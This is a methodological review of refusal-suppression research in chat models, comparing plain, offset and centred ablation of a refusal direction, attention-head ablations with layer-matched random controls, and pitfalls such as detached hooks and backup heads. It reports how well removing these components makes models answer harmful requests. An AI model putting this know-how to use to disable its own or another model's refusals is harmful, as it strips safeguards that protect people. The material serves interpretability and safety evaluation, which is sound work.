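Plain ablation sets every prompt's component along the refusal direction to zero, while the other edit sets it to the harmless average. Under either edit, the direction no longer distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones. Harmful prompts need a shift of 7 to reach the harmless average, but plain ablation shifts them by 12. It also shifts harmless prompts by 5, although they needed no shift on average.

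Plain ablation is therefore the same as offset ablation followed by a shift of −5 along r̂ on every prompt. That shift steers the model away from refusal and could reduce refusals by itself. A researcher can test this by applying the shift alone, which moves the averages to 7 and 0 but keeps the difference between them.

The result also depends on where the averages lie relative to zero. If the average is 2 for harmful prompts and −5 for harmless ones, the difference is still 7, but plain ablation moves harmful prompts by only 2 and pushes harmless ones 5 units towards refusal, so the direction may look irrelevant. If the averages are 40 and 33, plain ablation moves both groups by several times the difference, which may break the model.

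Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all such replacement values on one scale. In the example, a replacement value v has the dose

λ = (v − 8.5) / 3.5

Here 8.5 is the midpoint between the two averages and 3.5 is half the difference. The dose is 1 at the harmful average, −1 at the harmless average and about −2.4 at zero. In four chat models answering true-or-false questions, Ahmad and colleagues found that the response of later components was almost linear for doses between −1 and 1 but levelled off below −1. They only conjecture that the same is true of refusal. If it is, the effect of plain ablation in the example may not be proportional to the signal it removes.

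### Refusal as an affine function

A linear function of an activation is zero when the activation is zero, while an affine function can also have a constant term. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, argued that describing refusal requires this constant. They pointed out that typical activations often lie far from zero and that the usual level of a behaviour is rarely "none". They tested the idea on ten models, using the mean activation on harmless prompts as the reference point.

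The most striking case was Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network rather than a transformer. It answered a harmful request with digits and fragments of words under plain ablation, but with coherent text when the constant was included. An experimenter who saw only the first result might have concluded that the direction was essential to the model's language in general.

However, Marshall and colleagues illustrate this with a single prompt, and they don't say whether both edits covered the same layers. The harmless mean also wasn't perfectly neutral. Llama 3 8B refused harmful and harmless prompts at nearly equal rates only when the component lay beyond one of the two means by about half the difference between them. In the example, that would be 1.5 or 15.5 instead of 5 or 12.

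Concern about zero ablation predates this work on refusal. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) ablated directions with the mean because zeroing a direction can make it look important even when a more typical constant would do little harm. But in the image networks of *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), replacing feature maps with zero did significantly less damage than replacing them with their means, possibly because such features are often inactive, so zero is a common value for them and the mean is rare.

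The choice between zero and mean ablation should matter little when the mean activation is close to zero, and some evidence from individual units supports this. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the accuracy lost under each method across a set of grammar tests. In five models with average activations near zero, the two sets of losses correlated at 0.988 or higher. In GPT-2, whose averages are often far from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

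The edit that better suppresses refusal varies by model. *COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino et al., 2025) reports that plain ablation produced harmful answers to about 47% of harmful requests in Gemma-2-9B, against 78% for offset ablation. In Qwen2.5-72B the order was reversed, with about 88% for plain and 57% for offset. The reference value can't explain all of this difference, because the paper applied plain ablation at every layer and offset ablation at only one.

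### The zero point in eight models

*Centered Ablation* (Dang and Ngo, November 2026) isolates the effect of the reference value better. It compares three versions of the ablation on eight chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Dang and Ngo fitted each version on six different samples of prompts, which gave 144 combinations of model, version and sample. All three versions edited only the output of the last layer.

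At that point, the model has only two steps left. It rescales the activation to a standard length and multiplies it by a fixed matrix to get a score for each possible next token. The effect of plain ablation therefore has an exact formula:

new scores = τ × [old scores − √d · cos(x, r̂) · f]

Here d is the number of coordinates in the activation, and f is a fixed list with one number per token. The factor τ is positive, so it doesn't affect which token scores highest. The ablation subtracts a multiple of f that depends only on the cosine between the activation and the direction. Since that cosine is measured from zero, harmless prompts are largely unaffected only if their cosine is near zero.

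Dang and Ngo used the formula to predict the first token of each reply from activations recorded without any ablation. Across all 144 combinations, the prediction matched the token the model produced on 96.1% of prompts. Agreement was between 96.3% and 99.9% in seven models, but only 82.1% in Gemma-2-9B. They connect the lower figure to Gemma's tendency to start an answer and then deflect, but the deflection comes later in the reply, so it doesn't explain a wrong prediction of the first token. The high agreement in the other models confirms that the formula describes the edit, but it isn't evidence that the direction causes refusal, since the formula would apply equally to a random direction.

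The models differ in where zero falls between the harmful and harmless averages. The table gives those averages as cosines and the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer, according to a classifier from HarmBench, a public test set.

| Model | Average cosine, harmful / harmless | No ablation | Plain ablation | Offset ablation | Garbled under plain ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
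| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.32 / −0.28 | 6.7% | 10.3% | 69.1% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.43 / −0.21 | 9.2% | 33.6% | 65.5% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.53 / −0.02 | 11.7% | 52.3% | 53.9% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.68 / 0.44 | 2.1% | 14.7% | 13.9% | 50% |

In Llama-3.2-3B, zero lies roughly halfway between the harmful and harmless averages, so plain ablation moves harmful prompts only about half of the way to the harmless average. The direction would seem almost irrelevant to refusal if judged by that edit alone. In Qwen2.5-7B, zero nearly coincides with the harmless average, and the two edits have similar effects. In Gemma-2-9B, both averages lie well above zero, and plain ablation moves harmful prompts almost three times the distance between them. These comparisons are approximate because a cosine doesn't depend on the activation's length and the cosines come from one sample of prompts per model.

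Text breaks down when the subtracted scores outweigh the model's original scores, so that the same few tokens are chosen at every step. Dang and Ngo measure this by dividing the spread of the subtracted scores by the spread of the original ones. The ratio averaged 1.03 for plain ablation in Gemma-2-9B and never exceeded 0.90 in the other 138 combinations, where on average 0.6% of outputs were garbled. The boundary isn't sharp, since 20% of outputs were already garbled at a ratio of about 0.77 in a test with weaker ablations of Gemma.

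How harmful the broken Gemma seemed depended on the judge. On a sample of 120 garbled outputs, the HarmBench classifier labeled 1.7% harmful, while Llama Guard 3 labeled 98.3% harmful. Over all requests under plain ablation, Llama Guard labeled 64.8% of outputs harmful, compared with 14.7% for the HarmBench classifier. When garbled outputs counted as failures, the two figures were 15.8% and 14.4%. Depending on the judge, the same direction could therefore seem largely responsible for refusal or only weakly connected to it, even though ablating it mainly garbled the text.

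Centered Ablation, the method the paper is named after, changes the direction instead of the reference value. It removes the part of the direction that overlaps with the average harmless activation, so harmless prompts average about zero along the remaining direction. Both this method and offset ablation cut Gemma's rate of garbled outputs from 50% to 1%.

But the two corrections had very different effects on harmless prompts. In Llama-3.2-3B, plain ablation substantially changed the wording of 44% of harmless answers, compared with 72% for offset ablation and 26% for Centered Ablation. Offset ablation preserves the harmless average but still removes the differences among harmless prompts along the original direction. A claim that the direction is specific to refusal could therefore pass with one correction and fail with the other. MMLU would not reveal these effects, since scores moved by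 at most 0.7 points in every model. The share of reworded answers overstates the harm, though, because most of the changed answers were no worse than the originals.

These results apply only to edits at the last layer. Arditi and colleagues edited every layer and found that plain ablation in Gemma 7B did not push harmless activations far from their normal values, so zero was apparently an acceptable reference in that case.

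### Centring the random directions

Dang and Ngo also ablated one random direction in each of three models. The share of harmful answers rose from 11.7% to 12.5% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 9.2% to 11.2% in Llama-3.1-8B, and stayed at 2.1% in Gemma-2-9B. Plain ablation of the refusal direction fitted on the same sample raised it to 51.2%, 32.1% and 15.4%, respectively. One random direction per model is too few to measure how much the effect varies between random directions, and Dang and Ngo did not match the sizes of the edits.

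The paper mentions no centring of the random direction, so this is a null for plain ablation only. If a study centres the refusal direction and leaves the random one uncentred, the two conditions differ in both the direction and the operation. The matching control for offset ablation is

x′ = x − uuᵀ(x − μ)

where u is the random direction and μ is the same harmless mean. Each direction keeps its own reference value. If harmless prompts average 0.1 along u, the control sets the component to 0.1. Setting it to 5, the reference value for the refusal direction in the example, would add a steering vector that the refusal condition doesn't contain. For Centered Ablation, the researcher should instead remove the overlap with the average harmless activation from u as well.

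Centring a uniformly random direction will usually change little, because activations have only a tiny component along it. Centring matters more for the stricter nulls described earlier, such as directions fitted to shuffled labels or to two groups of harmless prompts, which can overlap with a component that all the activations share. Plain ablation along such a direction would shift the activations on every prompt by a large amount, and any fall in refusals could come from that shift. If the researcher had centred only the refusal direction, the null would then be too hard to beat.

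A control that matches the size of offset ablation has to use r̂ᵀ(x − μ), computed separately for each activation. In the example, plain ablation moves harmful prompts by 12 on average and offset ablation moves them by 7. A random push of 12 would be too large for a fair comparison with offset ablation, and would also disturb harmless prompts if the researcher applied it to them.

Much of the damage from replacing units can come from the replacement itself, even when the new value looks natural. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, replacing the units selected for a grammar rule with a mean value lowered accuracy by 7.88% on average, and doing the same to random units lowered it by 5.82%.

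### Which prompts should define the reference

Setting a harmful prompt's component along the refusal direction r̂ to the harmless mean replaces one signal with another instead of deleting it. If refusals then fall, this shows that a value typical of harmless prompts can change the model's decision. It doesn't show that the model would comply if the direction carried no information, because the edit supplies a value associated with compliance.

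Including harmful prompts in the reference can make the direction look irrelevant, just as it can for a component under mean ablation. In the example, the mean over equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts is 8.5, which moves harmful prompts only halfway to the harmless average. With three harmful prompts for every harmless one, the mean is 10.25, and they move only a quarter of the way. When Dang and Ngo built Centered Ablation from the mean of both kinds of prompt, they predicted that the edit would change the first token on at most 7% of harmful prompts in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. With the harmless mean, the figure was at least 70% in all eight models.

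Models can also refuse some of the harmless prompts. Siu and colleagues tested an extreme case by collecting activations under a system prompt that made the models refuse everything. In Llama-3.1-8B, this lowered the rate of harmful answers under offset ablation from 84% to 43%, but raised it under plain ablation from 62% to 84%. The fitted direction evidently still had a strong effect on refusal, so the fall under offset ablation plausibly came from taking the reference value from refused prompts. This isn't certain, because the two ablations covered different layers.

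If every refused prompt is removed from the reference set, μ describes prompts the model answered rather than harmless prompts. To support a claim that the direction detects harm, the researcher should select reference prompts by content and report how many the model refused. Selecting by the model's behaviour suits a claim about the decision to refuse, as long as the prompts in the final test were not used in the selection.

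The reference prompts should also resemble the harmful ones in length, format and subject, or μ will reflect those differences too. The choice of reference prompts also affects the direction, which is the difference between the harmful and harmless means. Petrov (2026), in *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, found that matching the subjects of the two sets determined whether the fitted directions affected refusal at all, though the study tested only one 2-billion-parameter model on ten prompts. A study can separate the two effects by keeping the direction fixed and recomputing μ from several sets of harmless prompts.

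The neutral value also depends on the token's position. Dang and Ngo fitted their offset on the last token of the prompt but applied it throughout the reply. They found that it was misplaced on the generated tokens in both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, in opposite directions. A reference value measured on replies would have to use replies to harmless requests, since a reply to a harmful request may already contain the refusal under study.

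To avoid depending on a single reference value, a researcher can set the component to several values between the harmless and harmful averages and report refusals at each, for both kinds of prompt. In the example, these values would run from 5 to 12, with zero tested separately because it lies outside that range. If refusals fall steadily as the value approaches 5, the component influences whether the model refuses within its normal range. If they fall only at zero, the result may depend on a value that the model does not normally produce.

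## Attention heads against random heads from the same layers

Some researchers trace refusal to particular attention heads instead of a direction. A chat model with 7 or 8 billion parameters typically has about 1,000 heads, and several studies report that disabling a few of them removes most refusals. A null control can disable the same number of other heads, but the result depends on which layers those heads come from, because heads in some layers matter more for everything the model does.

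### Heads said to carry safety

In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) disabled the heads of Llama-2-7b-chat one at a time. They scored each head by the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities on a harmful request with and without that head. Disabling the highest-scoring head for each request raised the share of harmful requests the model answered from 4% to 64%.

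This score counts any change in the output. Zhou and colleagues reason that if a model almost always opens with a refusal, almost any change must be towards answering. That is plausible, but a head could also score highly because the wording of the refusal changed or the output became nonsense. They also chose a head for each request and tested it on that same request. Their second method is a better test of whether the model has general safety heads, because it selects the heads whose removal most changes the final-layer activations across a set of harmful requests. Disabling three heads found this way raised the share of requests answered to 72%.

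The result depended heavily on the method of disabling the heads. One method made a head spread its attention evenly over all the tokens so far, and the other shrank its output almost to zero. For groups of one to five heads chosen using a whole dataset, spreading attention evenly raised the share of requests answered by an average of 68 percentage points on one test set and 63 on another. Shrinking the output raised it by an average of 2 points on the first set and 0 on the second. The top ten heads were also almost completely different under the two methods.

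Zhou and colleagues conclude that safety heads extract crucial information from the prompt, and that spreading a head's attention evenly prevents this. But shrinking a head's output to zero also keeps that information from the rest of the model. Much of the damage from spreading attention evenly may therefore have come from the unusual output it produced, an effect Li and Janson would call spoofing. The comparison isn't exact, because Zhou and colleagues seem to have tested each method on its own selection of heads.

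Zhou and colleagues compared single heads thoroughly, disabling each of Llama's 1,024 heads in turn by making its attention uniform. Most had a negligible effect, so uniform attention doesn't break the model by itself. The closest-matched controls for any one head are the other 31 heads in its layer. A head with a larger effect than all of them would have p = 1/32, or about 0.03. The study reports no results for random groups of heads.

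Its scoring also missed some of the damage. A reply counted as harmful if it contained none of about 40 stock phrases, unless it was very short or repetitive. When Zhou and colleagues disabled more than about three heads, the share of harmful replies fell again, partly because the model had started producing nonsense.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in a follow-up that disabled far more heads. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, they ranked heads by how strongly each one wrote along the refusal direction and disabled up to 200 at once. In four models, the share of replies that a safety classifier judged harmful rose substantially. But one model, Qwen-7B, increasingly apologized and said it wasn't sure what the user meant. These vague replies made up 0% of the total with 50 heads disabled, 4% with 100, 36% with 150 and 46%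 with 200.

A search for stock phrases would count a vague reply containing "I'm sorry" as a refusal, and a harm classifier would label it safe. Huang and colleagues attribute these replies to uncertainty or incoherence rather than recovered safety. This seems right, since removing 200 heads takes out about a fifth of the model's total. They report no comparison with random heads, so it is unclear how much of the earlier rise in harmful answers came from removing so many heads. A comparison with 50 random heads from the same layers would be especially useful, because the vague replies had not yet appeared when 50 heads were removed.

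The 2024 study found its heads mainly in early layers, while the 2025 study found them in middle and later layers, possibly because the two studies scored heads differently. An early head can affect refusal through later heads without writing along the refusal direction. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) describes such an arrangement in three models, where a gate head in an intermediate layer triggers later heads that amplify the signal. Disabling the gate suppressed most of the later contributions that Frank tested. A study that ranks heads by their direct contribution to the output can miss the gate and leave it in the pool from which random heads are drawn, which makes the null harder to beat.

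### Which heads make a fair comparison

Several later studies include comparison heads, but some of the comparisons are weak. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) tested models that can answer with or without written reasoning, and reports that removing refusal heads lowered a classifier's refusal score more than removing random heads did. The most influential refusal heads were in the lower layers, so random heads from those layers would be a fairer comparison than random heads from the whole model.

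*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) selected heads that aligned with a direction for refusing questions the model can't answer. Removing these heads usually reduced the activations' projection on that direction more than removing random heads did. But this measure is close to the criterion used to select the heads. Removing heads that write along a direction should reduce the projection on it, whether or not the model's replies change.

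*Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration* (2026) concerns refusals of harmless requests. Suppressing the 64 top-ranked heads cut these refusals from 52% to 13% and left the safety rate at 88%. The comparison heads were the next 64 in the ranking and a set of safety heads from earlier work, whose suppression lowered the safety rate to 45%. The top 64 were clearly the better target, but neither comparison set is a null control, because there was reason to expect both to affect refusal.

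The comparison heads also need the same treatment as the selected ones. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) found that fully removing heads reduced compliance with jailbreaks far more than scaling their outputs did, so partial scaling of random heads would not be a fair control for full removal. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) removed up to 10% of the heads it had identified when measuring a classifier's refusal score, but no more than 3% when generating replies, because removing many heads can make generation collapse. The score at 10% therefore can't be checked against replies generated with the same heads removed.

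### Choosing heads on one half of the data

Juli Huang, who was not part of the 2025 study, gives the fullest worked example of these controls, though it concerns copying in GPT-2 small rather than refusal. The model read four words and then the first three again, and had to supply the fourth, as in "apple river chair moon. apple river chair". Huang generated 200 such prompts and split them in half before measuring any head's effect, then used the discovery half only to choose heads and the held-out half only to test them.

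Huang zeroed each of the model's 144 heads in turn and measured how far the log-probability of the right word fell, in natural-log units called nats. The five heads with the largest falls on the discovery half became the candidates. Huang then compared their average effect on the held-out half with two sets of controls:

| Heads | Average effect (nats) | 5th to 95th percentile of draws |
|---|---|---|
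| Five selected heads | 0.412 | |
| 1,000 random sets of five | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| 1,000 layer-matched sets of five | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

A fall of 0.412 nats cuts the right word's probability by about a third. No control set produced a fall that large, so p was 0.001 in both comparisons.

Three of the selected heads were in the first layer, one in the second and one in the last. Huang drew each layer-matched set from the same layers in the same numbers, excluding the selected heads and never repeating a head within a set. These sets had nearly twice the average effect of sets drawn from the whole model, so part of an apparent advantage over random heads can come from the layers alone.

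All these figures are averages of single-head effects. Huang never zeroed five heads together, so the controls required no extra runs of the model. Only 10,164 layer-matched sets exist, so Huang could have checked all of them. However, this design can't show whether one head compensates when another is missing.

The p-value is also less impressive than it looks, because the selected heads were picked for being the strongest. Testing them on fresh data doesn't remove that advantage, just as it didn't for the best of many refusal directions. The ranking of all 144 heads isn't noise, since it was almost the same on both halves of the data, with a correlation of 0.974. The size of the gap is more informative than the p-value, with the selected heads having eight times the average effect of their layer-matched controls.

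### When random sets vary widely

Random sets of heads can differ much more than they did in Huang's experiment. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) studied heads that attend to the relevant part of a picture in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text. They selected 100 heads in each of 12 ways. They tested whether the model needed the heads by blocking the heads from attending to the image. They tested whether the heads could steer the answer by forcing them to attend to either the correct part of the image or a wrong one, then comparing the probability of the correct answer.

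In the blocking test, layer-matched random sets had almost no effect, with averages within 0.004 of zero. In the steering test, individual layer-matched sets scored from −0.34 to 0.84. None of the 12 selections did convincingly better than its controls, and the lowest p-value was 0.14. One selection scored 0.148, while its random sets averaged 0.147.

Two earlier studies of such heads each used a single random set as a control, one for steering and the other for blocking. A single set turned out to be fairly safe for blocking but almost useless for steering, which could only be discovered by drawing more sets. Kadir and Sonntag compared most selections of heads with 20 layer-matched random sets, but used 250 for the two selections that did best in the blocking test. Both beat all 250 sets, which was barely enough for significance after correction for 12 tests (12/251 = 0.048).

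Kadir and Sonntag also matched random heads on how much they attended to the image, and the blocking result held. Refusal studies could match heads on output size as well as layer.

### Zeroing after the heads have been mixed

A control can't rescue an experiment that ablates the wrong thing. In GPT-2 small, each head produces 64 numbers, and the attention block multiplies each head's output by its own part of a matrix called the output projection. If zᵢ is the output of head i and Wᵢ is its part of the matrix, the block adds the following to the residual stream:

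Attn(x) = W₁z₁ + W₂z₂ + … + W₁₂z₁₂

Zeroing head 3 should remove only that head's contribution, W₃z₃. Huang audited some existing code and found that it instead zeroed 64 of the 768 coordinates of the sum over all heads. Each coordinate can contain contributions from all 12 heads, so this removes part of every head's contribution and leaves most of head 3's in place.

For example, a block might have two heads that output one number each, z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 1. If the projection turns these into z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂, the block's output is (3, 1). Zeroing head 1 before the projection gives (1, −1). Zeroing the first coordinate of the finished output gives (0, 1), which isn't the result of removing either head.

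On the copying task, the effects measured by the wrong and correct methods had a correlation of 0.057 across the 144 heads, and the two methods' top five lists had no heads in common. Two unrelated lists of five would have no overlap about 84% of the time, so the wrong method was about as good as choosing heads at random. The same problem appeared in DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, where the correlation was 0.001.

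Comparing against random heads would not reveal this error, because the faulty code would treat them in the same way. Coordinates chosen for their large effect could still have a larger effect than random ones, and the study would then report a convincing result about heads it had never removed. Huang's code therefore checks that only the chosen head's values become zero before the projection, and that the original output returns exactly when the intervention is switched off. According to their published descriptions, the safety-head studies of 2024 and 2025 both intervened on individual heads correctly.

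### Important for copying or for everything

Zeroing a set of heads can hurt copying more than zeroing random heads does, even if the effect isn't specific to copying. To test specificity, Huang zeroed the same five heads on simple addition and subtracted the resulting loss from the loss on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats, so zeroing the heads caused a loss of about 0.273 nats on addition, two thirds of the loss on copying.

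Random sets of heads had an average difference between tasks of 0.011, but the middle 90% ranged from −0.130 to 0.163. The selected heads fell inside that range, with p = 0.078. Huang had committed in advance to one larger run with 500 prompts per task. In that run, the selected heads still beat both sets of controls at p = 0.001, but the difference between tasks shrank to 0.056 nats and its p-value rose to 0.274.

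These results are compatible. Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, so all later components can use their output. Heads like these can have a larger effect than nearly any other set and still affect many tasks. If a safety study compares its heads only with random heads, and only on harmful requests, its heads could also affect many tasks and the comparison wouldn't show it.

This failure did not occur in DistilGPT2, where the difference between tasks was 0.492 nats for the selected heads and 0.023 for random ones (p = 0.001). But addition was a poor choice of comparison task in both models, because neither could do it. GPT-2 small got no sums right and typically gave the correct answer a probability of about 1 in 1,700, so lowering that probability further doesn't remove an ability. A task that the model performs well, but not perfectly, would be a better test of specificity.

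### When refusal starts near 100%

GPT-2 small copied the right word 99.5% of the time, so its confidence could fall a lot without changing its accuracy. Its accuracy on addition was already 0%, so it could not fall. Refusal studies often start from similar extremes, since chat models refuse nearly all plainly harmful requests and almost no harmless ones.

If p is the probability of a refusal, its log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)). Suppose that ablating a set of heads always lowers the log-odds by 3:

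| Log-odds before ablation | Refusal probability before | Refusal probability after |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 99.9% | 98.2% |
| 1 | 73% | 12% |
| −5 | 0.7% | 0.03% |

Starting log-odds of 7 are realistic, since the odds of a refusal opening in Foo and Lee's main model were about 940 to 1. With 100 prompts, the change in the first row means fewer than two lost refusals, or none if the model always produces its most probable opening. A control that lowers the log-odds by only 0.1 would give nearly the same refusal count.

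A ceiling on the refusal rate can also exaggerate the difference between the target heads and their control. If the log-odds of refusal start at 3, a target that lowers them by 4 reduces the refusal rate from 95% to 27%, while a control that lowers them by 2 reduces it only to 73%. The control reproduces half of the change in log-odds but about a third of the change in refusal rate, so a study that reports only refusal rates would overstate how specific the effect is to its heads.

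*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) reports an effect that would not have shown up in a refusal rate. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The model almost never refused them, although it refused many of the same questions when it had to answer in its own words. The researchers suspected that the attention heads that choose an answer letter were suppressing refusal. They identified ten such heads on one set of questions and ablated them on another, using both zero and mean ablation.

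On questions that the model mostly refused in open form, the probability of the word "I", which opens nearly all its refusals, rose from between 0.007 and 0.008 to about 0.05, a roughly sevenfold increase in the odds. The correct letter still had a probability of about 0.65, so a count of refusals would have shown little or no change. With random heads from the same layers, the probability of "I" barely changed.

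The random heads rule out a general effect of losing ten heads from those layers, but they don't show that the answer heads suppress refusal in particular. Ablating the answer heads lowered the probability of the correct letter from 0.77, and the lost probability had to go to other tokens. The word "I" might have gained along with every other non-letter opening. Epifantsev and colleagues could test this by checking "The" and "To", the two most common openings of the model's ordinary answers. If those also rose sevenfold, the result would be weak evidence that the answer heads suppress refusal.

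Without the instruction to reply with a single letter, the probability of "I" was about 0.5, so the ablation restored only a small part of what the instruction had suppressed. In Qwen3-8B, refusal did not return, but this is weak evidence against the idea because the ablation barely changed the answer letter, which it was meant to disrupt. Epifantsev and colleagues limit their causal claim to Llama, which seems right.

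A continuous score can detect small changes, as *Steering to Say No* (2026) points out for the log-odds of refusal words, but it covers only the wording it measures. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) used the log-probability of "I can't" in Llama-3.2-3B, where about 88% of refusals began with those words. A randomly chosen refused prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen answered one about 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A study therefore needs the score to compare the target with its controls, and the full replies to check whether the model's behaviour changed.

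### Moving a head's output to another prompt

Even a specific effect doesn't show what a head contributes. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, separated four findings that researchers often treat as one: removing a head impairs performance on a task, a classifier can read the task from the head's output, restoring the original output repairs the damage, and moving the output into a different prompt makes the model perform the original prompt's task there.

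Quirke tested heads for simple tasks such as arithmetic, comparing numbers and working out times, in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-7B, ablating five heads did 1.875 nats of damage on time problems and at most 0.486 on other kinds of problem. Restoring the leading head's output over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from ablating that head. The head seemed to signal which operation the model should perform.

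Quirke then moved this head's output from a prompt about adding times into a matching prompt about subtracting them, which raised the log-probability of the answer that addition would give by 1.209 nats. As a control, moving in the head's output from a differently worded subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of that same answer by 1.338 nats. The head had therefore carried over something general about the other prompt rather than the instruction to add. Without the control, the first result would have looked like a successful transfer of addition.

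Eight heads or groups of heads repaired the damage at prompt positions, but none passed the transfer test. Moving their outputs had almost no effect, pushed the answer in the wrong direction, or had no more effect than the controls. The full test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, with just 25 prompts per task.

The positive controls are also inconclusive. A vector known to carry a task raised success from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for something else. Quirke's transfers had to override an explicit instruction. In a tiny model trained for the purpose, moving an internal state did override the instruction, but only in one of three training runs. Quirke therefore claims only that the first three findings don't establish a transferable instruction, not that the models lack one.

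For refusal, the equivalent test would move a head's output from a refused request into a similar request the model answers. If the model then refuses, the same head's output from another harmless request should not also cause a refusal. Even then, the head might carry the opening words of a refusal instead of a judgement about harm, because refused requests all lead to similar replies. Quirke's controls include prompts with the same answer but a different task. The counterpart here would be a prompt the model declines for a reason unrelated to harm, such as not knowing the answer. If the head's output on that prompt causes just as many refusals, the head is not specific to harm.

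## Searches that find no refusal circuit

Zeroing an attention head sometimes leaves refusals unchanged. The head may still play a part in refusal, because the result would look the same if the code failed to zero the head, the measure was too coarse to register a change, or another head compensated for its loss. A study that finds no effect therefore needs positive controls more than null controls.

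### Zeroing 336 heads one at a time

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, searched for a refusal circuit in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers with 12 heads each. Zeroing each of the 336 heads in turn lowered the refusal rate by 0.00. Kwon suspected that the hook, the code that changes an activation while the model runs, had failed to attach, which would make every head look irrelevant.

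*What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) describes an early run in which the hooks had silently detached and the results looked just like a genuine null. After that, Alam counted an ablation's result only if the ablation changed both the next-token probabilities and the wording of the reply.

Kwon first removed all the attention in one layer, and the model still refused 100% of the time. This result was ambiguous, because a hook that did nothing would have given the same result. Kwon then compared the model's scores for the next token with and without the ablation. Removing the attention in layer 12 changed the scores by a vector of magnitude 123, and removing a single head changed them by about 23, so the hook worked.

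A change of length 23 is still small. The model scores about 152,000 possible tokens, so the typical score changed by about 0.06. The change may have been larger for refusal words, but Kwon measured the head ablations by counting refusals, and a refusal rate that starts at 100% can stay near there even if the tendency to refuse weakens considerably.

Next, Kwon removed the attention from more and more layers, starting with the first. Removing the first layer's attention was enough to reduce the refusal count to zero, but the replies to both harmful and harmless prompts were strings of unrelated words. With all attention removed, the model gave the same string of gibberish for every prompt. None of the ablations met Kwon's standard for removing refusal, which requires the model to change from refusing to giving coherent harmful answers, without comparable damage on harmless prompts.

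Kwon concludes that no single head or layer is necessary for refusal. The data support this for heads, at least on the prompts and measure used, but the claim is too strong for layers. In Phi-3-medium, a 14-billion-parameter model, removing the first layer's attention cut refusals from 100% to 69% on 16 prompts. It also made the text less coherent, so the damage wasn't specific to refusal. Removing the attention from any one of the other 39 layers left refusals near 100%.

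### Searches that look in the wrong place

Kwon didn't test MLP blocks. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) reports that ablating 0.1% of MLP activations in the same model cut refusals from 93% to 12% while the replies stayed coherent. A null result for single heads therefore doesn't extend to the whole model.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal*, gave Qwen2.5-7B questions with two possible answers and told it either to answer or to withhold the answer. They copied activations from one run into the other at the last three tokens of the prompt. Copying any one of 84 heads had no effect, and neither did copying only the attention output or only the MLP output at layer 16. Copying the full state at layer 16 made the refusing run give the correct answer every time, and made the answering run refuse 84% of the time.

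The full-state result is a useful positive control because it shows that copying activations at this layer and these tokens can change the model's behaviour. But the full-state patch replaces much more than the attention-only patch does. The full state is the residual stream, which contains everything that more than 30 earlier attention and MLP blocks have written, while the attention-only patch replaces one block's contribution. The failed patches show that layer 16 doesn't produce the signal by itself, but a few heads in earlier layers could still have written most of it, so the signal isn't necessarily spread over many components. Liu and colleagues say that their controls are evidence against the simplest accounts based on a few components but are not a full circuit decomposition. The refusals also came from an instruction to withhold an answer, so the result may not hold for refusals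 of harmful requests.

The same study contains a null result that did not hold at deeper layers. In Qwen2.5-32B, copying states at layers 16, 22 and 26 had no effect, which at first looked like a limit of the method. Those layers are in the second half of the 28-layer 7B model but in the first half of the 64-layer 32B model. Copying the answering state at layers 40, 48, 54 and 58 fully restored the 32B model's preference for the correct answer.

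### How a backup hides a component

Self-repair is the tendency of later components to make up for one that researchers have removed. These later components are called backups. A search that removes one component at a time can miss both the original component and its backup.

Suppose component A outputs 6 on harmful prompts, and component B outputs 5 only when A's output is missing. The model refuses if the total exceeds 3.

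| Ablated | A | B | Total | Refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 0 | 6 | Yes |
| A | 0 | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| B | 6 | 0 | 6 | Yes |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

Ablating A or B alone leaves the refusal in place. On a continuous score, ablating A alone would lower the total by 1 and ablating B alone would not change it, so A would look minor and B irrelevant. Ablating both lowers the total by 6. Ablating B therefore has no effect while A is present but lowers the total by 5 once A is gone, which identifies B as a backup. Ablating a component that does nothing would have no effect in either case.

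A continuous score is enough to find simpler forms of redundancy. If A and B both always output 6, ablating either one lowers the total from 12 to 6, which changes the score but not the refusal count. Both measures miss the redundancy only when the backup is dormant.

Testing every pair of heads in Kwon's model would take 56,280 ablations and could miss any backups that appear only after three or more heads are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* instead starts from a set of heads already known to matter. It measures every other head's effect with that set present and with it removed, then ranks the heads by how much their effect grows.

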